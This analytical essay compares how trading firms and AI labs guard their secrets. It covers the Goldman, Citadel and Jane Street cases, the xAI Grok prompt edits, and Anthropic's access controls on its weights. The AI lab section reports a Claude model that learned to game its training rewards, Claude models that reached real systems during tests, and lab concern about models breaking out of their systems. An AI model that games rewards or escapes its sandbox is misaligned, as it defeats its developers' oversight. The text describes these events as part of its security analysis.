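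Samarth Agrawal, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, fared worse in court after he copied and printed thousands of pages of its trading code. In August 2013 the same appeals court upheld his convictions, as Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code Under Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statutes* (2013) explains. The three judges agreed on the stolen goods charge but split on the trade secrets charge. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) describes the choice between paper and an electronic copy as the difference between prison and freedom.

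The remaining law, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, protects trade secrets, so it didn't matter that the code had no physical form. But it covered only secrets "related to or included in a product that is produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. The government argued that Goldman had produced its system for commerce because the system traded on stock exchanges. The judges rejected this reading because it would exclude almost nothing. When they asked for a product that affected commerce but fell outside the law, the government couldn't name one. They concluded that a product is "placed in" commerce when it has reached the market and "produced for" commerce while the owner is preparing it for sale. Goldman's system met neither definition. Goldman never meant to sell or license it, since its profits depended on nobody else having it.

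The result was perverse, because a firm that kept its software entirely to itself lost the law's protection. Cooley's *Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit Narrows Scope of Federal Laws* (2012) warned companies that they could no longer seek prosecution under either law for the theft of software they used but did not sell. Judge Calabresi joined the ruling but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt what Aleynikov did, and hoped it would restate the law.

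Congress broadened the law in December 2012 with the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act. The law now covers a secret related to "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce, so the owner doesn't have to sell anything. The change couldn't apply to Aleynikov, because Congress can't make past conduct criminal. It matters to AI labs because they sell access to their models but keep their training code to themselves. Under the 2012 ruling, weights that a lab was preparing for sale might have counted as part of a product, but training code would have been doubtful. Both should now be covered. The Economic Espionage Act's separate offence of stealing secrets for a foreign government never had the commerce restriction, and it carries up to 15 years in prison, against ten for ordinary trade secret theft.

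### The New York case

In September 2012 Manhattan's district attorney charged Aleynikov again over the same conduct, under state law. The main charge was unlawful use of secret scientific material. New York's legislature created this offense in 1967, after thieves photocopied a drug company's manufacturing instructions and returned the originals, because copying alone might not have counted as larceny. The law makes it a crime to make a "tangible reproduction or representation" of such material, intending to appropriate its use.

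In 2015 a jury convicted him on one count of this offence, but the trial judge threw out the verdict because the defendant had never put the code on paper. An appeals court restored the verdict in 2017. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, unanimously agreed on May 3, 2018, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018). The court held that the code itself need not be tangible as long as the copy is, and that a file takes up physical space on a server's disk. The Second Circuit had considered a different question, whether Goldman's code was a physical thing before he copied it. The New York judges added that a person who memorised the code would have made no tangible copy, so this law doesn't cover know-how that an employee takes away only in memory. Jane Street's 2024 lawsuit against Millennium was about that kind of know-how.

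In October 2018, more than nine years after Aleynikov's arrest, a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served, and he vowed to appeal (Newsham 2018, *Coder Gets Time Served In Goldman Data Theft, Will Appeal*). A prosecution this slow may deter others, but it does little for a firm whose secrets lose their value within months or a few years.

### Pu at Citadel

Pu first worked for a trading firm in Red Bank, New Jersey, which prosecutors did not name. In March 2010, the day before he resigned, he copied thousands of the firm's files, including all the source code for its high-frequency strategy and the code for its infrastructure. Before leaving, he assured the chief financial officer that he would take no code. This account comes from the prosecutors' *Government's Sentencing Memorandum Concerning Defendant Yihao Pu* (2015). Withdrawing his access when he resigned would not have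 prevented the copying.

He joined Citadel in May. His job included improving its trading strategies, so Citadel let him read a folder of what it called alpha data, the predictions its algorithms made about price movements. Citadel limited and monitored access to its network, monitored employees' computers, disabled the ports for storage devices and told new employees that such devices were forbidden. These measures went further than Goldman's in trying to stop people carrying files out of the building.

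From about November 2010, Pu gave himself extra rights on his work computer, bypassed the block on storage devices and hid what he was doing. He took thousands of files. He fed the predictions into his personal trading account and lost about $40,000, according to Justia's summary of his appeal, *United States v. Pu* (2016). His losses are consistent with the idea that part of a trading firm's edge lies in equipment and execution, which he could not copy, but one person's results are weak evidence of what the data was worth.

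Citadel confronted him on August 26, 2011 about suspicious activity on his work computer, more than nine months after he first got round its security measures. He was still an employee. When Citadel asked whether he had taken confidential information, he walked out. Citadel had told him not to destroy anything, but he moved his hard drives to a friend's apartment, and the friend later threw six of them into a canal. *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Stealing Trade Secrets*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, describes how a colleague, Sahil Uppal, gave him three of Citadel's files and later helped him hide the evidence.

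Citadel did better at detection than Goldman, because it caught Pu while he still worked there. But once the files were at his home, Citadel could only dismiss him and ask for his computers. He handed over a few and said they were all he had. The firm needed the FBI, which searched his apartment in October. His theft from his earlier employer in New Jersey, by then a year and a half old, seems to have come to light only because he stole again and Citadel noticed.

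### The price of a copy

Pu pleaded guilty in 2014 to one trade secret offence against each firm, and in January 2015 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He also had to pay $759,649 for Citadel's investigation. Uppal received three years' probation for obstruction of justice.

The prosecutors had asked for 87 to 108 months. The guideline range for a federal theft sentence depends heavily on the loss the victim suffered or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. Everyone agreed that neither firm had lost money. The New Jersey firm even sold the infrastructure code in 2010 for $6 million in cash and another $10 million in scheduled payments. The prosecutors therefore relied on intended loss, which they estimated from what the firms had spent developing the secrets, about $10.1 million at Citadel and $2.1 million at the New Jersey firm. They reasoned that a thief avoids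 those costs and can start trading sooner.

In February 2016 another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, set the sentence aside. The judges accepted that development cost was an easy figure to use (quoted in Hawkins 2016, *Wisconsin Law Journal*), but asked whether the government had proved that it was the right one. They concluded that the trial judge's findings did not show that Pu had intended a loss of about $12 million. They also set aside the restitution because nobody had given a complete account of what the investigation cost.

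AI labs could face the same difficulty in measuring their losses. An employee who copied a model that cost $300 million to train would avoid that cost, but the lab would still have the model. The lab's loss would depend on who used the copy and for what, which may take years to become clear and might never be provable.

### Why change control did little

Goldman's programmers followed a set process to change its trading software. They copied the code, edited and tested it, and merged their edits with other people's work, after which the edits could become part of the software that ran each day. Controls on this kind of process usually apply when a programmer proposes an edit or someone releases it. Aleynikov copied the code, as his job required, but then sent the copy to Germany. Code review would not have caught this because he didn't propose an edit.

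The controls that would have caught the faults at Knight and Two Sigma would not have detected his copying either. The running code still matched the approved code, so comparing their hashes would have shown no difference. An auditor who checked every release that June would have found the same tickets and approvals whether or not he had copied the code.

Change control can make copying easier. Reviewers have to read the code under review, and engineers chasing a fault need to read other teams' code, so firms have good reasons to let many people read nearly everything. If 25 programmers can all read the whole system, any one of them can take it, whereas splitting them into five teams, each with access to a fifth of the code, limits a thief to that fifth. But reviews then have to stay within the team, and a fault that crosses two teams' code takes longer to find. A longer search would have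 done more damage at Knight, where staff spent 45 minutes looking for the source of their bad orders.

A form of change control could have helped Citadel at one point. Pu could not copy the files to his own devices until he had altered his work computer's settings, which he had no authority to do. A nightly check of each computer's settings against the approved ones might have flagged his changes in November 2010. The lesson for firms is to treat security settings as part of production, as the British rules treat risk controls, even on research computers.

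Goldman's rules for working from home included a more direct safeguard against copying. Staff away from the office could reach the code only through a remote desktop session on their office computer, so they could read and edit it while the files stayed on the bank's network. Someone could still photograph the screen, but capturing half a million lines at 50 to a screen would take 10,000 pictures.

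### Thefts that nobody reported

*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Former Goldman Sachs Computer Programmer for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2010), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, quotes the FBI's Joseph Demarest as saying that such thefts are hard to detect because the stolen thing isn't missing, "it's duplicated". This limits what anyone can learn from these cases, since a theft becomes a case only if the firm notices it, chooses to report it and persuades a prosecutor to act. Many firms may prefer to settle quietly, because a trial can expose their secrets further and embarrass them in front of clients.

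The four thefts described here were from Goldman, Société Générale, Citadel and the firm in New Jersey. If firms notice half of all such thefts and report half of those, the four known cases imply a total of 16. If they notice a tenth and report a fifth of those, the total is 200. The court records give no basis for choosing between these totals, so the cases can't show how often employees of trading firms steal code, or whether the firms keep secrets better than AI labs.

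The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. They over-represent thieves who moved files, which leaves records that memorising code doesn't, and thieves who were careless or greedy enough to attract attention. Pu's two thefts are known partly because he continued after the first. A count of charges would also include some that ended in acquittal. In 2015, for example, a New York jury acquitted Aleynikov of unlawful duplication, one of the three state charges against him.

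Court records also can't show how many people the controls deterred. Citadel's ban on storage devices may have stopped a hundred employees from taking a few files home, and none of them would appear in those records. A firm could learn more by asking a trusted employee to try to copy a harmless marked file from the trading code to an outside server, and recording whether anything blocked the attempt and how long security staff took to notice.

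## Jane Street v. Millennium, 2024: strategies that leave in people's heads

Sergey Aleynikov and Yihao Ben Pu left evidence because they moved files. An employee who remembers how a strategy works leaves no such evidence, and blocking uploads or storage devices doesn't stop him. Jane Street's lawsuit against Millennium, a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion, was about this kind of loss. In February 2024 two Jane Street traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, resigned and went to Millennium. They had traded options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price by a set date. In April Jane Street sued both men and Millennium, claiming that the traders had taken a secret options strategy, though it didn't accuse either man of copying files.

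The parties settled that December without a trial, so no court decided whether the strategy was a trade secret or whether the traders had used it at Millennium. All three defendants denied wrongdoing.

### What Jane Street alleged

Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) contains most of the firm's account, though its lawyers redacted nearly every detail of the strategy. The firm says it began studying the market in 2018. In 2023 it deliberately made expensive trades to test whether a surprising pattern was real, then developed signals and rules of thumb to profit from it. The team grew from five people to about twenty-five, and profits multiplied in the second half of that year. Schadewald ran the desk that traded options on the S&P 500 index. Spottiswood reported to him and managed the strategy's implementation.

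The evidence of theft was circumstantial. Jane Street's profits from the strategy fell by more than half in March, the month after Schadewald left. Millennium hired Schadewald and, soon after, Spottiswood, and confirmed that both were active in the same market. Jane Street also alleged that its broker twice stopped processing its orders in March because a new competitor, trading in the same way, had pushed the broker past its margin limits. Jane Street argued that the only reasonable inference was that Millennium was the competitor and was using the strategy.

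Two skilled traders who entered a lucrative market with only their general experience could have left much the same evidence. Jane Street also conceded in its complaint that its former traders weren't relying on sophisticated automated trading at Millennium, so there was no program to compare with Jane Street's. Jane Street argued that general skill couldn't explain such a sharp fall in its profits.

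Schadewald replied in a signed statement, reported in Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). He said he and Spottiswood could not have cost Jane Street more than $150 million in February and March, because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He suggested that Jane Street had lost money by taking extreme risks.

The gap between the two figures is less decisive than it looks, because a small competitor can cost a large one far more than it earns. Suppose Jane Street normally buys a million options at $100 that turn out to be worth $110, making $10 million. A newcomer who wants 50,000 of them bids the price up to $105. The newcomer makes $250,000, but Jane Street's profit falls to $5 million, a loss twenty times the newcomer's gain. This requires a small buyer to be able to move the price a long way. Jane Street alleged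 that a large rival's arrival in this market "could not go unnoticed", but the details are redacted.

### Secrets in open court

Jane Street had unsuccessfully asked Judge Paul Engelmayer to hold the first hearing, on April 19, in private. Its lawyer warned that even naming the country involved would help others work out the strategy. The defendants' lawyers then let slip that the country was India. The hearing also revealed that the strategy had made $1 billion in 2023.

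Judge Engelmayer refused to bar the defendants from using the strategy during the case, because money could compensate Jane Street if it won. According to Hedgeweek, he said that the firm had "identified smoke" but "not established a fire". Jane Street later withdrew its request for an injunction, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024).

Judge Engelmayer also doubted that Jane Street had identified a trade secret at all. On May 16 he told the firm to "put up and identify your trade secret" within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Ordered to Detail Secret India Trading Strategy* (2024). Jane Street objected that a precise description would give the traders it accused of theft a "roadmap" for taking more. Engelmayer at first let only the court and outside lawyers see the filing, but in June he ruled that the two traders must see it too, Bloomberg (2024) reported.

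For the rest of the evidence, Engelmayer (2024), in *Jane Street Group, LLC v. Millennium Management LLC et al*, set access rules something like those a careful firm might use. The traders could see only documents they had written or received at Jane Street, so they couldn't see how the firm had changed its methods since they left. Two Millennium lawyers who took no part in trading decisions could see everything, but Millennium's business staff could not. Millennium could also hire outside experts to explain the technical material.

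In July the judge threw out the defendants' counterclaims, including one that Jane Street had sued in bad faith. The two sides then disputed whether the strategy was a "textbook" one. Jane Street produced a text message from January 2024 in which Schadewald allegedly mocked Millennium's volatility traders because "they all do the same dumb strategies". Jane Street argued that Millennium's traders would already have been using the strategy if it were well known, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Says Ex-Trader Mocked Millennium Before Joining* (2024). The message might show that Schadewald knew a better strategy, but it doesn't show that the strategy belonged to Jane Street.

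The parties settled days later. Claims Journal (2024), reprinting a Bloomberg report, said that the terms were secret, that both traders still worked at Millennium, and that preparing for trial had threatened to expose more than either firm might have liked.

By then, press reports about the lawsuit had prompted India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), to examine Jane Street's trading. SEBI said so in an interim order of July 3, 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). It named two reports, one of them about Schadewald's statement. SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating an index of bank shares to profit from options on it, and barred four of the firm's companies from the market. It lifted the ban later that month, after Jane Street deposited $564 million in alleged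 unlawful gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Allowed to Resume Trading in India, SEBI Says* (2025).

SEBI's claims are also allegations. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October* says that Jane Street's appeal cites two reviews from late 2024 that reportedly found no proof of manipulation. As of October 21, 2026, the tribunal had yet to rule on the firm's request for more documents (Tiwari 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). The public record also doesn't show whether the trading SEBI objected to was the strategy in the lawsuit. SEBI might have noticed Jane Street without the lawsuit, because it separately saw unusual price swings and very large positions on days when options expired. Even so, the sum in escrow is nearly four times the profit that Jane Street claimed to have lost to the two traders. A firm that sues over a secret should expect people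 other than the defendant to take an interest in the secret.

### What the firm had relied on

Jane Street's main protection was a contract. Schadewald had signed a new version of his confidentiality agreement six weeks before he resigned. The agreement covered information kept in his "mind or memory" and remained in force after he left. Both traders also received payments when they left, in return for confirming that their confidentiality duties continued.

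The agreement exempted "general skills, knowledge and experience", as such agreements usually do, but still counted such knowledge as confidential when combined with Jane Street's confidential information. An experienced trader may know that options near expiry are often mispriced. Jane Street would presumably consider it secret that they are mispriced by a particular amount after a particular signal. But a trader who has learned the second fact can't easily trade as if he knew only the first, and an outsider watching his orders can't tell which he is using.

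The firm also limited access to sensitive data and strategies with passwords and encryption. According to Jane Street, Spottiswood advised against sharing the strategy's details inside the firm and against letting interns work on it, and Schadewald suggested leaving its profits out of an internal record in case the numbers drew attention. Bloomberg Law also described a staffer who tried to find an e-mail list of the governing partners and gave up after learning that the firm didn't want one circulating.

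Jane Street could have asked employees to sign non-competes but usually didn't, which it attributed to its open and collaborative culture. The traders argued in court that an order against trading on what they knew would amount to a non-compete they had never signed. They said they had left largely because they were disappointed with their pay for 2023, when the strategy made $1 billion.

Jane Street said that about twenty-five people had kept a very valuable secret for months, and that it knew of no rival with anything similar. It also said it had never sued a former employee in the 24 years before this case. Both points support Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that trading firms can keep portable secrets. But Jane Street also said it lost the secret within weeks of one resignation. If that is right, the secret had been safe mainly because the people who knew it stayed.

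If Jane Street's claim was wrong, we can learn little about leaks from the case, and some evidence supports the defendants. Their lawyers argued that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results after the traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). SEBI later calculated that Jane Street had made 365 billion rupees on the exchange between January 2023 and March 2025, or about $4.3 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate. But Jane Street might have earned even more without a competitor, and SEBI's total covers all its trading there.

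### Making people wait

Firms that don't want to rely on a promise pay people to wait before joining a rival. Someone on garden leave is still an employee. A non-compete applies after employment ends, and the firm may or may not pay for the wait. At quantitative firms, waits of six months to a year are common, and some senior people wait up to two years. Jane Street alleged that traders who change firms typically take some time off, whereas Schadewald and Spottiswood started at Millennium almost immediately.

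Whether a firm can enforce the wait depends on where the employee works. New York has no general statute on noncompetes, so judges ask whether a restriction is reasonable, and they are usually more willing to enforce it when the employer pays for it. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a broad ban in December 2023. Senators introduced the latest proposal in October 2026, and it would cover only healthcare workers, according to Epstein Becker's *New York Proposes Bill Aimed at Prohibiting Noncompetes for Healthcare Workers* (2026).

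Florida, where Citadel now has its headquarters, has moved the other way. Under its CHOICE Act, which took effect in July 2025, an employer that follows set procedures can hold well-paid staff to garden leave or a non-compete for up to four years, and judges must generally enforce it by injunction. British courts enforce a restriction only if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect an employer's legitimate interest. The government proposed a three-month cap on non-competes in 2023 and consulted again on reform in late 2025. California, where several of the leading AI labs are based, generally refuses to enforce non-competes at all.

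### How quickly a secret loses value

Waiting works only if the secret goes stale. Suppose a secret loses half its value every h months. The share left after t months is

share left = 2^(−t/h)

| Length of leave | Half-life 6 months | Half-life 12 months | Half-life 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 84% | 92% |
| 6 months | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 24 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |

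A year of garden leave protects a secret well if its value halves every six months, but poorly if it halves every two years.

A year's paid leave may still be worth paying for in the second case. If a strategy is earning $1 billion a year when a trader who knows it resigns, and its earnings halve every six months, it will earn about $720 million more in total, $540 million of it in the first year. If they halve every two years, the total is about $2.9 billion, with $845 million in the first year. The leave protects more money with the slower decay, but it also leaves more exposed when it ends, about $2 billion against $180 million. If a rival with the secret would take half the earnings, a year's delay would save the firm at least $270 million, far more than even $5 million in salary for each of two traders.

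The formula assumes steady decline, but Jane Street's strategy was still growing when the traders left. In such a case, the secret could be worth more after a year's wait than before it. A change such as a new exchange rule can also destroy a strategy overnight.

The half-life of a secret signal is hard to find because firms don't publish how fast their signals fade. The best evidence comes from public signals. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), the finance professors David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 signals that academic papers had reported as predicting share returns. Compared with the original studies' data, average returns from trading on these signals were 26% lower after that data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% is an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck in the data. They estimate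 that the further 32 percentage points came from investors reading the papers and trading on them.

A leaked signal may keep some value, since the published signals in the study still earned about 42% of their original returns on average, though the study ignored trading costs, which might have eliminated the rest. Aschenbrenner's informants, however, thought an hour's conversation could reduce their firm's alpha to about zero.

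It is also a poor guide to the right length of leave. The 58% is an average over all the years after publication, so it doesn't give a half-life. Publication makes a signal available to everyone at once, whereas a departing trader tells one firm, which has its own reasons to keep quiet. The signals also mostly predict returns over a month or longer. Signals used to trade within seconds may fade faster as competitors improve, or more slowly if few rivals have the equipment to use them. A firm would do better to set the length of leave by measuring how long each of its own retired strategies took to lose half its profit.

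### Holding people with pay

Deferred pay can discourage traders from leaving. A firm that owes a trader $9 million, payable in three equal parts over the next three years, can cancel whatever remains if he joins a competitor. But the new employer can make up the loss. If Millennium had expected to make $100 million from a strategy, replacing $9 million in lost pay would not have stopped it from hiring a trader who knew the strategy. Deferred pay is therefore less effective against moves that involve a valuable secret, which worry the firm most, than against other moves.

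Since December 2025, New York has barred employers, with some exceptions, from requiring employees to promise to pay them a sum for leaving before a set date. The statute does not mention cancelling or clawing back incentive pay, according to Mondaq's *New York State And City Legislative Update*. A second bill, which was awaiting the governor's decision in November 2026, would treat a bonus as wages unless the employer had clearly told the employee that it was entirely discretionary, according to National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026). That could make it harder to cancel a bonus after a trader resigns.

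An ownership stake gives staff a reason to protect the firm's secrets as well as to stay. If a trader's savings are in the fund that uses a strategy, passing the strategy to a rival costs him money directly. The effect is weaker for a junior employee with a small stake, and it disappears if the firm buys out an employee's stake when he leaves.

### Open firms and walled firms

Renaissance Technologies, a quantitative fund manager, is the usual example of a firm that shares information widely among its staff and relies on pay to keep them. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), describes researchers with access to the trading system's source code and staff who invest in Medallion, a very profitable fund closed to outsiders. Sharing helps because Renaissance combines its signals in one system, and researchers with access can see whether a new idea adds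 anything to the existing ones. Despite the pay, two researchers left for Millennium in the early 2000s. Renaissance sued, and Millennium later settled.

Millennium organises traders into pods, teams that run semi-independently and don't share strategies with the rest of the firm. Jane Street alleged that this structure let Millennium profit from other firms' secrets while isolating "tainted" pods and denying knowledge of those secrets. Millennium replied that it forbids staff to bring in confidential material without a thorough review. Pods also limit leaks, because someone who leaves one can't describe what the others do.

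Walls between teams slow research as well as the search for faults. Two teams may spend a year finding the same signal, and nobody can combine one team's forecast with another's. Jane Street told the court that its more collaborative culture produced stronger strategies than its competitors had, and that trust among staff would suffer if former employees could use its secrets elsewhere.

Jane Street's own arrangement lay between these two. It restricted access to its most sensitive strategies, yet the traders on this one worked daily with its researchers and engineers. Restricting it further would have been difficult, because the people who ran the strategy had to understand it. Access restrictions can keep the other 2,600 employees from learning the strategy, but a firm has only contracts, pay and paid leave to keep the twenty-five who know it from using it elsewhere.

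## xAI and Anthropic: how AI labs control changes and access to weights

Jane Street relied on contracts and pay to protect its strategy because its traders carried it in their heads. AI labs have the same problem with know-how, but their weights are stored in files, and their live models run on code and written instructions, so software can restrict access and changes to them. Most public information about these controls comes from the labs' own posts, and outsiders have checked little of it.

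### The edits to Grok

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt contains written instructions that a chatbot reads before it answers a user. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change and explained it in a post on May 15. In the post, which VentureBeat quoted at length, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

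This was the second such edit in three months. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. xAI gave the same explanation in May (The Decoder, 2025).

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget. Users could see for themselves what Grok was writing, but the account of how the edit got through is xAI's own, and no outside investigator appears to have checked it.

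Editing a prompt is much like editing the parameters in Two Sigma's database, because it changes the model's behaviour without changing the code. Two Sigma's review process didn't cover such edits, but xAI says its own did, so xAI already had the right rule and lacked a way to enforce it.

X users also spotted the change in Grok's behaviour much sooner, within hours, whereas Two Sigma took 21 months to find its altered parameters. The May edit was crude, and millions of people could see the results. If an edit had instead made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's products, no single answer would have looked odd, and someone would have had to compare thousands of answers from before and after the change to find it.

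Publishing the prompts helps only if they match the ones Grok uses. xAI could ensure this by having a separate program compute the hash of the live prompt and refuse to load any version that a second person hasn't approved. This check works better for prompts than for models that a firm retrains every night, because prompts are short and people write them by hand.

Reviewing prompts wouldn't catch every fault. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI said an update to code upstream of the bot, live for 16 hours, had brought in obsolete code that made Grok echo extremist posts. If that is right, the cause was closer to Knight's forgotten Power Peg code than to a rogue edit.

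### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases a model's protections on what the model can do. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, has one standard for preventing misuse, chiefly to make weapons, and another for preventing theft of the weights. Anthropic activated both in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, before deciding whether that model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which is entirely self-reported, describes more than 100 new security controls and goes into detail on four.

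The first of these is two-party authorization. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically, which limits when a thief could use a stolen account. If 200 accounts can open the weights at any hour, for example, they have a total of 4,800 account-hours of access a day. If staff instead make 20 requests a day for two hours of access each, the total falls to 40, and a thief would also need a colleague's approval.

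The second person can still approve requests out of habit, as members of a change advisory board can. Anthropic's report doesn't give the share of requests for access to weights that approvers refuse.

The second control, a form of egress control, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would give staff time to notice a copy in progress. Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it expected to reach limits that low only over time. It considered the other measures good practice borrowed from security-conscious organisations, but thought this one more unusual. Of the four controls, this one is the closest to the exit check that Knight lacked.

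The third control allows only programs on an approved list to run on the company's devices. Goldman Sachs lacked this safer kind of list for websites in 2009.

The fourth concerns changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Anthropic requires extra review of some changes, a cryptographic signature showing who made each change, and a designated team to own the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic doesn't specify which changes get the extra review, so outsiders can't judge its definition of a material change.

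### Attackers outside the standard

The security standard commits Anthropic to strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It excludes government programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded them because it expected that a model at this level would not make them much more dangerous than they already are, and that further testing would confirm this.

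The standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can ask for temporary access. It covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to those systems.

If a lab has 1,000 employees and 80 of them can get access to those systems, the standard is meant to protect the weights against the other 920. In the trading cases, Goldman had given Aleynikov access to its code and Citadel had given Pu access to its predictions, so their counterparts at Anthropic would be sophisticated insiders. The 80 still need a second person's approval, and the limits on outgoing data apply to them too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls would be enough to stop them.

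The standard's reason for excluding governments doesn't work as well for insiders. A government may gain little from a stolen model that helps novices with weapons, but an employee with access could sell the weights to a criminal group that would gain a lot. The standard covers the criminal group but not the employee who could supply it. Anthropic said it was committed to strengthening its defences against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

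Anthropic reported that third parties had reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also reported holding several security certifications, some of which required audits. The public mostly has to rely on Anthropic's description of these independent checks. Anthropic said it was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls, but did not say how many there were.

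### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the new version added public goals that Anthropic would grade itself on and regular risk reports that outside experts would review under certain conditions. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. That goal covers altering a model as well as copying it, whereas the ASL-3 security standard focused on theft.

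TIME reported in February that the new policy also drops Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards. Anthropic's published grades will now reflect a missed security goal, but the miss may not stop the next training run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, describes a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences that began in early April. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work.

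Blocking traffic by default goes further than the 2025 speed limit, which only slows data on its way out. Under the block, data can't leave unless someone has approved the destination. But the post doesn't include figures for how many accounts still have standing access or how far the speed limits have come down.

The accounts it removed included automated ones. Anthropic wrote that it now has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as the usual risk of theft. None of the trading firms had to worry about a model breaking out, although Knight's router came close, because it was a program inside the firm that did the damage with permissions the firm had given it.

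### Controlling changes to training

The August post also describes a kind of change control for research. In reinforcement learning, a lab rewards a model for good results on tasks. Each task runs in an environment, a program that sets the task and scores the answer. If a flawed environment rewards cheating, training may change the model's weights so that it cheats. An edit to an environment may therefore change the future production model, even though it looks like ordinary research code.

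By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating. Repaired environments had to pass the new review before being used in another training run.

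A month-long freeze is disruptive, and a trading firm could hardly stop changing its models for that long. The freeze worked for Anthropic as a one-time fix, but a lab that needed one every year would do better to vet environments as they came in.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. Similarly, Knight's staff ignored 97 e-mails, although nobody had told them the e-mails were warnings. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals, as a trading firm might recheck changes that staff labelled minor.

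Anthropic also had to undo some training in February 2026, when it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun to game its rewards. It went back to a saved copy of the weights, discarding three days of work, and changed the training environments before continuing because the model would otherwise probably have picked up the same habit. Knight's rollback in 2012 went wrong because the firm did not stop the flagged orders coming in.

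### Where Anthropic's controls fell short

The spring effort mostly left out evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially those run by outside companies. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during such tests because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since built a monitor for its own evaluations that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

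Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argued in a letter that Anthropic might never have found the incidents by itself. According to dates Anthropic gave Congress, the first happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and the company started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In the August post, Anthropic said it planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own testing, so that report didn't depend on a lab's account.

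The other failure concerned ASL-3 itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. The filters guard against misuse, not theft, but the gap resembles the one at Two Sigma because a control existed but did not cover one route.

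### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clearest public account of how it approves code is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). According to the post, more than one person had to approve a change to the infrastructure code before it could be merged into the deployed version. Access to the storage that held weights also needed several approvals and expired if nobody renewed it. Outgoing traffic could reach only destinations on an approved list. OpenAI allowed exceptions for research if other controls made up for them. It said that an outside security company had tested the research environment, but did not publish the results.

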